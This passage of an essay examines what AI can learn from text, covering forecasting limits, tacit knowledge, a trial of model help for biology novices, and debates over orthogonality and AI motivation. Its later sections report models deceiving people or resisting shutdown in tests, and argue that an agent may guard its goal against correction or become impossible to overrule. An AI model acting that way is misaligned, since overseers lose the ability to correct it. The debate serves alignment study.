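Steering works when the operator can see what is happening and correct it. Nobody could remove the toads once they had bred, so people had to predict the effects correctly before releasing them.

### Situations without precedent

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which something happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, reports a survey of people who build forecasting bots. Among the builders of the top 15 bots, 40 per cent said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 per cent in the bottom half of the winners. But forecasters need past cases to calculate a base rate, and reading more about the same cases doesn't give them new ones.

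Suppose people have released ten comparable predators and none did serious harm. If the probability of disaster per release were p, the chance of ten harmless releases would be (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still about 5 per cent when p is 26 per cent. Ten good results are therefore compatible with a disaster in one release out of four. A model that has read a thousand articles about those ten releases still has only ten cases to learn from. To predict better, it has to reason from mechanisms, such as what the animal eats and what its poison does, and this depends on someone having studied them.

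Precedent has been a poor guide to progress in AI. According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. The post lists this among their failures. Some experts reply that even good forecasters must sometimes be wrong, and that these errors may be one large mistake repeated, since different AI abilities tend to improve together. Specialist knowledge may not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics that 169 people had made in 2022. Overall, experts in those subjects did no better than superforecasters.

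### Forecasts that change the result

A bot's forecast of the oil price in a Metaculus contest has no noticeable effect on the price. Advice that people act on is different. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if depositors expect no trouble, and that they withdraw more money the higher the published risk:

actual risk = 0.1 + 0.8 × published risk

Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent risk of failing without a published forecast, and each percentage point in a trusted system's published forecast adds 0.8 points to that risk. If the system publishes 10 per cent, the actual risk becomes 18 per cent. If it corrects its forecast to 18, the risk rises to 24.4. The only accurate forecast is 50 per cent, so the system can be accurate only by making the bank five times as likely to fail. Reading every banking history would help it estimate the 0.8-point effect, but it would still have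 to choose between an accurate forecast and a safer bank.

The effect grows when many people consult the same model. A farmer who asks what to plant may get the answer "ginger", because ginger has sold well for years. That is good advice for one farm, but if five thousand farmers get the same advice in the same week and follow it, the price will probably collapse at harvest. To predict this, the model would need information about how many other farmers were getting the same answer, and its training data describes markets from before anyone used it.

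## Practical knowledge that was never written down

A farmer deciding whether to plant ginger also relies on things that nobody has written down, such as which corner of the field floods first and which buyer pays late. An AI can't learn these things from training text or find them by searching. Michael Polanyi and Friedrich Hayek gave different reasons why so much knowledge is unwritten, and the reason affects whether an AI could get it some other way.

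### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People now call such knowledge tacit. His earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), uses cycling as an example. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how she does it.

His explanation is that the cyclist focuses on the road while relying on many small movements to stay on it. If she focuses on the movements, she rides worse, just as a batsman misses the ball if he looks at his bat. To describe the skill, she would have to focus on the movements, which work only while she is focusing on something else.

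Polanyi considered two objections. The first is that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. He agreed that this helps in training, but said that a learner who has mastered the separate movements still has to discover how to combine them. The second is that people do teach skills, so they must be able to put them into words. Polanyi replied that a teacher's instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow them, and that through this effort the pupil learns something the teacher could not say.

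He thought expert judgement worked the same way. A medical student can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but the list is useless until she has practised applying it to patients. People also recognise a familiar face at once, although any description they could give of it would fit millions of other faces.

This argument shows that people can't put some of their knowledge into words, but not that a machine can't acquire it. Software can now learn to recognise faces from photographs without anyone writing down what makes each face different. Language models learned grammar in a similar way. Most speakers can't state the rules they follow, but every sentence they write is an example of those rules. A model can therefore learn a tacit skill from text if the skill leaves traces there, though some skills, such as cycling, leave hardly any.

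### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning on the grounds that no single person ever has all the facts a planner would need. Those facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces that different people hold. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent whose knowledge consists almost entirely of temporary opportunities.

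Hayek argued that statistics can't replace this knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and what someone should do may depend on those differences. For example, knowing that Queensland has 400 idle trucks doesn't help a grower who needs a refrigerated truck in Cairns this afternoon.

Most of the knowledge Hayek describes, such as "My truck is free until six", would be easy to write down, unlike the cyclist's balance. People leave this knowledge unpublished because it will soon be out of date, nobody has asked for it, or they profit from being the only ones who know.

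Hayek thought that prices carry much of this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why the price rose. An agent can read prices too, so it can benefit from much local knowledge that it never sees. But prices leave out effects that nobody buys or sells. For example, the price of sugar in 1935 didn't reflect the harm that cane toads, released in Australia to protect the sugar crop, would do to native lizards.

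He also allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result as the market, but he objected that the information would never reach such a mind. If he was right, a planner that thinks a thousand times faster is hardly better off until somebody gives it that information.

### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how much of a practical skill scientists could pass on in writing. He followed the spread of the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. By the summer of 1971, two government laboratories and five university departments in Britain had built one or were trying to.

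Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins traced twelve important transfers of information, and in four of them someone went to work at another laboratory for a time. Most of the British laboratories learned directly or indirectly from one government defence laboratory, which he called Grimbledon.

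Many laboratories still failed after a first visit and had to visit or telephone again. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it could not find out why the copy failed. Learning from a go-between did not work either. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A language model that has read every paper on the subject is in much the same position as the go-between.

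The written sources lacked several kinds of information, including distances, which circuit diagrams don't show. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes someone working from a correct diagram who naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode is then too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode on a metal frame.

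Some of the builders did not know which details of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be made very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

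Researchers also withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that you always publish enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it.

Each of these missing facts can be stated in a sentence. The capacitor's position is now in print, and a model can learn it. So most of what Collins documented could have been written down but wasn't, because nobody had noticed it or somebody wanted to keep it secret. The ability to get all the parts working together is a better candidate for knowledge that could not be written. One builder called this a "black art", and he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

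Collins admitted that this case was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was new and few people had relevant experience. Instructions also improved. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American team that set out to follow it still first telephoned its authors to check the measurements.

Sometimes the missing knowledge takes much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists did not manage to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality of sapphire until 1999, about 20 years after the original. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

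In a later book, Collins located an important kind of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individuals, according to a review by Taber. Language models may be best placed to learn this kind, because people show much of it in how they write to each other. A model can detect when a condolence letter is too cheerful, though few etiquette books specify how much cheerfulness is too much.

### A trial with laboratory novices

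If the go-between problem still holds, a beginner should get limited help from a model that has learned about laboratory work only from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five molecular biology tasks without human guidance. One group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

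| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The two groups differed by only one person on the core sequence, which is no evidence that the models did harm and only weak evidence that they were useless. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

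Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, about 14 would if they also had a language model, but the number could be anywhere from 7 to 26. On this estimate, a large benefit is unlikely, and a small one or none is quite possible.

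The models did help people get started. At all but one of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage, and its members completed the cell culture task about six days earlier. They also requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers about which to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

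More than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture. The researchers had expected it to be hard, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor and must judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The participants' success counts against Polanyi's followers, since it suggests that much of this supposedly tacit skill was available online, perhaps mostly on video.

The trial measured what novices could do with mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. The results can't show how much today's models would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as an estimate of the worst case. They note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer of the kinds of errors that held participants back. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which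 ran the trial, recommends repeating such studies regularly.

Internal studies by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more worrying results. They found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That does not contradict the trial, in which four people with models also succeeded. To know how much the models contributed, we would need the success rate of similar novices without them.

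### Tests that models pass and specialists fail

Models do far better on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting than the trial might suggest. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 13 language models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent on a test of laboratory methods and troubleshooting, compared with 31 per cent for human experts. These figures come from the developer of one of the models, but AISI, an independent tester, found something similar a year earlier. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models up to 90 per cent ahead of human experts at giving troubleshooting advice.

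Models have not outperformed people in every such comparison. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the OpenAI models tested scored above the human average of 40 per cent on 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments. A second test had 108 questions, each describing the result of following a protocol that contained a serious error. The models had to say how to fix the protocol, and none matched the median expert's score of 42 per cent. These were 2025 models, so the second result may no longer hold.

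Still, the scores are surprising if practical know-how can't be written down. A likely explanation is that scientists now write down much of what laser builders shared only by telephone. They ask about failed experiments on public forums, and equipment suppliers publish long lists of common faults. A model can learn from failures in thousands of laboratories, many more than a specialist can remember from her own work and her colleagues'.

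### Why good advice may not produce results

One reason both findings can be true is that whoever writes a test question has already looked at the experiment, decided which details matter and put them into words. The man with the capacitor on his bench could have described his circuit accurately to an expert without mentioning the length of the wire. Even a model that knew about the effect of long wires might then have suggested a dozen other faults instead. Examiners writing this up as a test question would have had to mention the wire, which would have given the model the clue that the builder lacked.

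How much a model helps also depends on who is asking. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can tell that a suggestion is wrong and ask a better question, while a novice may just follow it. Participants in their study who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

Even correct advice can have no detectable effect on how many people succeed if the last step depends on manual skill. In an invented example, half of all novices reach the last step and one in ten of those completes it, so 5 per cent succeed. If a model's advice gets 80 per cent of them to the last step but doesn't improve that skill, 8 per cent succeed. In a group of 77, that is about six people instead of four, a difference that no trial of this size could distinguish from chance.

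AISI's results fit this account. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for an experiment as people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model group would have. This effect is much larger than the one Hong and colleagues found, but writing a plan requires no laboratory work. AISI considers knowledge "far from sufficient" for a model to support laboratory work as well as a researcher with a doctorate.

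Poor manual skill can't be the whole explanation, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models beat human chemists' average score on a set of more than 2,700 questions but could not reproduce published research. Each question tests one piece of knowledge, while reproducing a study requires getting a long series of decisions right, including some that the paper never mentions.

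### Knowledge inside firms

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied an argument like Hayek's to AI in an essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that much of the most useful information is "locked up in the brains and private databases of millions" of people and organisations. In a discussion with readers, he added that a company rarely has one database with everything an outsider would need. The information is spread in small pieces across the organisation, and workers could not put some of it into words. An AI could ask them questions, but Lee doubted that it would get answers much faster than a person. If a stranger began asking all the employees oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell them to stop answering.

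The scientists Collins studied behaved much as Lee would expect. They gave information to people they knew, and preferred those who had something to offer in return. One laboratory got help because a member had been best man for someone in another department of the source laboratory. Hosts answered visitors' questions honestly, but some volunteered nothing, and the visitors did not know what to ask.

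But Lee's stranger is a poor comparison for an agent that the company has put to work. A manager can tell employees to answer its questions, give it access to the maintenance records and let it follow their work for months, as a new employee would. The company has a strong reason to do this if it wants the agent's help. The knowledge may still stay inside that company, so an agent at another firm would have to learn it from scratch.

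### What each route costs in time

An AI may be able to interview a company's employees much faster than a person can. If 500 employees each need an hour to explain their work, one interviewer holding six conversations a day takes about four months. Five hundred copies of a model could finish in an afternoon if the employees were all free. Lee's claim about speed is therefore right for a single conversation but not for a whole company. The employees still spend 500 hours in total, and the company gets only what they can put into words.

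Recording people at work can capture some of what they can't put into words. Cameras, instruments and computer activity logs produce training material without anyone having to describe the work, and the popularity of YouTube in the trial suggests that video conveys manual skills better than text does. But a camera doesn't record how hard a hand is pressing. Recording also takes as long as the work itself, so examples of rare events accumulate slowly. If a dam's gate jams once in fifty years, collecting ten examples takes fifty years at ten dams or one year at five hundred, assuming all the owners share their records.

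If nobody has the knowledge yet, someone has to experiment. Lee and his readers disagreed about how much AI could speed this up. Lee argued that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Simulations depend on simplifying assumptions that only a real test can check, and a supplier might deliver a part that doesn't match its specifications. One reader replied that engineers build new skyscrapers without first having a few prototypes collapse. That is true, but they rely on earlier engineers' tests of materials and studies of buildings that fell down, and there are no such records for a predator that nobody has released in a particular valley.

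The time that an AI can save depends on how the work divides between thinking and waiting:

total time = number of rounds × (time to plan a test + time to run it)

Suppose a team needs six rounds of field trials to develop a pest control, with one month to plan each round and five months to run it. The project takes 36 months. If an AI does the planning instantly, the project takes 30 months. A better planner might need fewer rounds. It might also run all six rounds at once and finish in five months, but only if no round depends on the results of another.

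The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked that to a very fast mind, events in the outside world "would appear to unfold in slow motion" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). He was describing an advantage, but such a mind would also have to wait a very long time, by its own standards, for a crop to grow. Idle Words' sceptical talk *Superintelligence* questions whether an electronic mind could avoid having to learn on a human timescale, including through long conversations with human tutors.

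Sceptics tend to overlook that what a model learns can be copied. Each laboratory that wanted a TEA laser had to send its own people to learn, whereas a developer can train one model on the results of an experiment and copy its parameters to thousands of machines. The first model may take as long to learn as a person does, but copying it takes almost no time. This works only if what the model learned is stored in its parameters. If an agent only writes notes for other agents, the notes may omit a necessary detail, as happened with the laser's capacitor.

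How long an experiment takes also depends on what it is meant to find out. In 1935, feeding cane toads to a few captive native predators would probably have shown within days that the toads' poison was dangerous, though someone would first have had to suspect the danger. Measuring the effect on sugar yields would have taken several harvests. Nobody could have observed how the toads would spread across northern Australia without releasing them.

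## Whether knowing what people value leads a system to act on it

Even if Queensland's growers had learned from a test on captive animals that the toads were poisonous, they might still have released the toads, because they were losing money to beetles and had no financial stake in the lizards. Whether such knowledge affects a decision, by a person or an AI, depends partly on whether judging an act to be wrong gives anyone a motive not to do it, which is an old question in moral philosophy.

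### Judgement and motive

Internalists say that anyone who makes a sincere moral judgement has some motive to act on it. A doctor who sincerely judges that lying to a patient is wrong must feel at least some pull against lying. The pull may be weak, and exhaustion or depression may overcome it, but someone who feels none hasn't really made the judgement. Externalists say that the motive comes from elsewhere, usually from a desire to do right or from concern for other people. Most people have such desires, so judgement and motive usually go together, but someone without them could judge that lying is wrong and feel no pull against it.

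Externalists draw much of their argument from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which holds that reason can tell us what is true and how to get what we want, but can't by itself make us want anything. Knowing that a bridge is unsafe keeps a walker off it only if she wants to live. Some internalists also agree with Hume that beliefs alone can't motivate, but they conclude that a moral judgement is something closer to an attitude of disapproval, and not a belief.

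The hard case for internalists is the person who knows that an act is wrong and does not care. A con man may understand exactly why it is cruel to take a widow's savings. He knows what she fears and which excuse she will accept, and this knowledge makes him good at fraud. An externalist would say that he judges fraud to be wrong but is not motivated to avoid it. Many internalists would reply that when he calls it "wrong", he is only reporting what other people call wrong.

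For anyone worried about an AI, it hardly matters who is right about the con man, because the widow loses her savings either way. If internalism is true and a model does something it has just called wrong, we should conclude that it never made a sincere moral judgement, but we would learn this only after it had acted. A model can learn what people value, and give moral advice that they rate highly, by learning which acts people condemn and why. The con man has the same kind of knowledge, and it need not come with a motive under either theory.

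### Do ethics professors behave better?

If moral knowledge improved conduct, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a series of studies. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields at American universities. They asked about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother, answering students' emails and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against what the professors did.

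The ethicists held stricter views on some of these matters but did not behave better overall. About 60 per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the non-philosophers, a difference that could be due to chance.

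This counts against the idea that reading more ethics makes people noticeably better. It doesn't show that moral knowledge has no effect, because everyone in the study already knew the basics, such as that other people can suffer. The ethicists differed from their colleagues mainly in knowing more arguments, which can also provide more excuses. It is also weak evidence about a system whose motives come from training, because professors of every subject start with ordinary human feelings, and a machine might have no such feelings for its knowledge to guide.

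### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a machine's intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Under this orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

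His argument is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. A simple formula for choosing an action makes this clearer:

score of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × value(outcome)

An agent that maximizes expected value scores each action by adding up the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the highest score. Reading more and reasoning better improve its probability estimates. Its values are a separate part of the formula, so the same improvements would help both an agent that values healthy children and one that values knowing the number of grains of sand on Boracay. Pinker, the optimist discussed earlier, accepts this much when he distinguishes being smart from wanting something.

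Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might still have a stronger desire, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its makers might also have built it so differently from a person that it has nothing we could call beliefs and desires, though it is still effective at bringing about some result.

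Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. He adds in a note that it doesn't imply that giving a machine any goal one likes would be easy. It also doesn't establish which goals are likely in a machine trained on human writing. The thesis is therefore enough to refute the claim that a capable AI must act sensibly, but the claim that a capable AI will probably act badly needs a further argument about how developers make such systems.

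### Would a very intelligent agent see that its goal is pointless?

Critics of the thesis think that Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves too much out. Their favourite example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Bostrom discusses it himself. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains like anyone else, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel as bad as it would on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, and therefore intelligent by Bostrom's definition.

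The critics answer that a mind able to outwit humanity would have to be good at reasoning in general. It would have to discover mathematical truths, which can't be seen or touch, so they see no reason it couldn't also discover that agony on a Tuesday matters as much as agony on any other day, or that paper clips aren't worth a civilisation. They think a genius who is right about everything except evolution is possible but would be rare. They add that evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet people have reasoned their way to goals that have nothing to do with reproduction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar complaint about the usual story, in which an AI masters human moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses it to question its instructions to make paper clips. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

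For this argument to give any reassurance, all of the following have to be true:

1. Some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone happens to want.
2. Any agent intelligent enough to be dangerous would find out what they are.
3. Finding out would give it a motive to pursue them.
4. That motive would be strong enough to override the goals it already had.

The first premise is moral realism, and the third is a form of internalism. Both are respectable and have many defenders. The second seems weaker. Reasoning can expose contradictions, but a false moral view need not contain any, and the values of Parfit's man contain none. A reasoner that makes its strange values more consistent could end up with values that are perfectly consistent but still strange. The comparison with mathematics helps less than it seems to, because getting the mathematics wrong will make an engineer's bridge fall down,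 whereas getting morality wrong doesn't reduce the number of paper clips a paper-clip maker produces.

Intelligent psychopaths also seem to count against the third and fourth premises, though defenders can reply that even the most intelligent psychopath is weak evidence about how a mind thousands of times more capable would behave.

Even if each of the four premises is plausible, the argument may be unlikely to hold, because it needs all of them to be true. If someone gives each a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent. Even if they are all true, an agent that always acted on the moral truth could be dangerous to us. It would be, for example, if a universe of tiny contented minds turned out to be better than one with people in it.

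### The nanny and the genie

The stories about literal-minded machines that Pinker attacked also led to a more practical dispute, mainly about whether a system would stop if it knew it had misunderstood its instructions.

The cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore thought that a system that knows what people value would act on it. The main example in his 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, is an AI that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine. Its makers protest that this isn't what they meant, and the AI carries on even though it knows they are right. Loosemore found this incoherent. Any system that clever would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. When everyone it is supposed to please objects to its plan, it has excellent evidence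 that its reasoning has gone wrong. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

He thought this assumption came from imagining AI as a logic engine with a single goal written into it as a formula. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many weak constraints act at once and no single one can dominate. Everything in such a system, including its goals, would depend on context. He counted about seven billion people as working general intelligences of this second kind, and none of the first. He predicted that a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself along safer lines. In another version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he said only that the result would "probably" be safer.

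Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013 with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". If you tell a sufficiently clever genie, "I wish for my values to be fulfilled," it knows what you mean, perhaps better than you do. But it still chooses by the criterion it already has, and knowing what you mean changes that criterion only if the criterion refers to what you mean.

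Comparing two designs for the agent that fights beetles makes the disagreement easier to judge. Suppose releasing a predator would kill 90 per cent of the beetles and traps 60 per cent. The first agent's score is the percentage of beetles killed, so it releases the predator. It may know that the growers love their lizards, but its score doesn't account for this. At most, the knowledge helps it predict that the growers will try to interfere.

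The second agent treats the order to kill beetles as evidence of what the growers want. From everything it has read, it gives an 80 per cent chance that they would see dead wildlife as a disaster, worth −200 points, and a 20 per cent chance that they care only about beetles. Its calculation is

value of releasing the predator = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × (−200) = −142

value of setting traps = 60

The second agent sets traps. If the growers objected to those as well, it would revise the probabilities and reconsider. Both agents have read the same books, but Loosemore's description fits only the second, for which a protest from its makers is evidence of a mistake. The first agent has no contradiction to notice, because "My goal is to kill beetles" and "the growers wanted something else" are both true.

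Engineers might give the first agent the second's caution by adding what Loosemore called "checking code", which would compare the system's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought this an extremely good idea but warned that it could fail in the same way as the original goal. If the check only requires the programmers to be satisfied, the system's easiest way to pass might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore found this odd because the system was supposed to ask before doing anything, including rewiring someone's brain. His reply works if asking first is a rule that the system can't trade away, but Yudkowsky's objection stands if approval is one more quantity to maximise.

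Bensinger's deeper point was that programmers would have to specify a system's goal before either they or the system understood human values well enough to get it right. He imagined them writing a simple "seed" program, which would then improve itself until it was far more intelligent than they were. By the time it understood human values, its goal would already be in place. Telling the seed to adopt better values once it was clever enough wouldn't help, because someone would have to define "better values" in code that a simple program could follow. Bostrom argues that the system wouldn't fix the mistake itself, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, and so has a reason to prevent changes to it.

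On this view, if a system is given a goal before it understands what its developers mean, the goal stays wrong however much the system learns. If developers can wait until the system understands what they mean, they can use that understanding to specify the goal. When Loosemore and Bensinger were writing, nobody knew which order developers would follow.

### Understanding comes first

Language models learn what people mean by kindness, fraud and consent during pretraining, before post-training shapes how they act. Developers can use that understanding to do the shaping. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to principles written in plain English, so nobody has to define "harmful" in code. The developers then train the model on the improved answers.

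In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should take this as good news. He said they had never expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to be unable to understand human values. In his account, they had seen two other problems as hard: writing down what people value in a form a computer could use, and making an AI care about it. He thought GPT-4 had come close to solving the first, because it could judge whether a described outcome was good or bad almost as reliably as an average person.

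Barnett had evidence that MIRI once took this first problem seriously. In a 2017 talk, its then director Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. In an earlier story by Yudkowsky, someone asks a device to get his mother away from the centre of a burning building, and the device throws her out of the building. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science in general.

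Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the story. He said that since 1996 he had not expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values mattered because more complicated values are harder to get into a system's preferences by an unreliable method, and that being able to predict those values doesn't make a system prefer them. He compared the progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful but don't address the main difficulty.

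One participant summarized Barnett's claim as saying that a very short program could now point to human values by asking GPT what is good. A critic replied that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this makes AI safe. The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer can question a model millions of times during training, which isn't practical with strangers on the phone. But the critic is right that a source of good answers doesn't make an AI system safe until something makes the system act on them.

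Soares objected to the standard of success. He thought it was easy to know that a woman in labour needs an ambulance when the car has a flat tyre, and that many harder dilemmas were easy too. He doubted that answers to dilemmas identify a goal that would still be safe if an extremely powerful system pursued it as hard as it could. When Barnett pressed him for a prediction, he proposed training a model only on text up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should aim for, a test close to the experiments with vintage models. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with the indirect approaches that later researchers proposed, such as aiming for what people would want if they knew more.

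When MIRI's supporters said that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not have them, one researcher objected by asking how they could know. A model acts by producing text, so it is hard to distinguish predicting a helpful answer from trying to give one. If a model reliably does what people want, at some point it becomes perverse to insist that it doesn't care. Another participant was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences, but asked whether they would still care under pressure, in unfamiliar situations, and when much more powerful. This seems the most useful way to put the question, since experiments can test the first two conditions without settling what "caring" is.

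A year later Barnett restated his claim more simply. People had feared a machine that would follow its instructions to a disastrous extreme, he argued, but language models mostly carry out instructions as people intend. He is right about ordinary instructions, and this removes the most common reason for expecting that kind of disaster. It doesn't settle what a model will do when it understands its instructions but has some other reason to depart from them.

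### Do human concepts lead to human motives?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends the argument about timing. A model already has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness when post-training begins, so when developers reward honest answers, training can build on the existing concept. Without it, training would have to form some accidental substitute. Carlsmith agrees that a mind can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. He claims only that having the concept early makes it more likely to become one of the system's motives.

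He contrasts this with natural selection, which pessimists often use as a warning. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. One explanation is that selection could never have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. It had to work through hunger, lust and affection for children, which stopped leading reliably to reproduction when circumstances changed. A developer who wants an honest model doesn't face that particular obstacle.

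Carlsmith also thinks people who worry about AI should count the good cases along with the bad. A chatbot's decent behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is evidence that training works, just as bizarre behaviour there is evidence that training is unreliable. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons a person can recognise, such as finishing the task. But he expects a full understanding of current models would reveal quite strange motives, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives.

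Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that a model acquires a preference just because a concept appears in its training text. In an online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose for the sake of argument that it does. The text often mentions free people getting what they want, so a superintelligence might come to care about this slightly, as one preference among millions. They think even this would probably go badly, because the other preferences would distort it and "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of the world. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous animals.

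Carlsmith largely accepts this reasoning for a system that decides the whole future by itself, but he says no one should build one. He wants an AI that follows instructions, refuses to deceive people or seize control, and that people can still correct. Such a system could have rather odd motives and still be safe, much as software that recognises cats in photographs can be reliable enough to use even though it doesn't see cats as we do.

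The two sides disagree about how much harm an error in a system's motives would do. If an agent that advises a sugar cooperative has a slightly wrong idea of the growers' interests, it will give some bad advice, which the growers can reject. The same error in a system that nobody can overrule could be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become impossible to overrule, and think its willingness to be corrected would be hard to preserve as it became more capable. Carlsmith hopes people will be able to overrule AI for long enough that it can help make its successors safe. The human-like concepts that systems form early are good evidence for his view of present systems, but weaker evidence about whether people will stay in charge.

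### What the corpus says about AI

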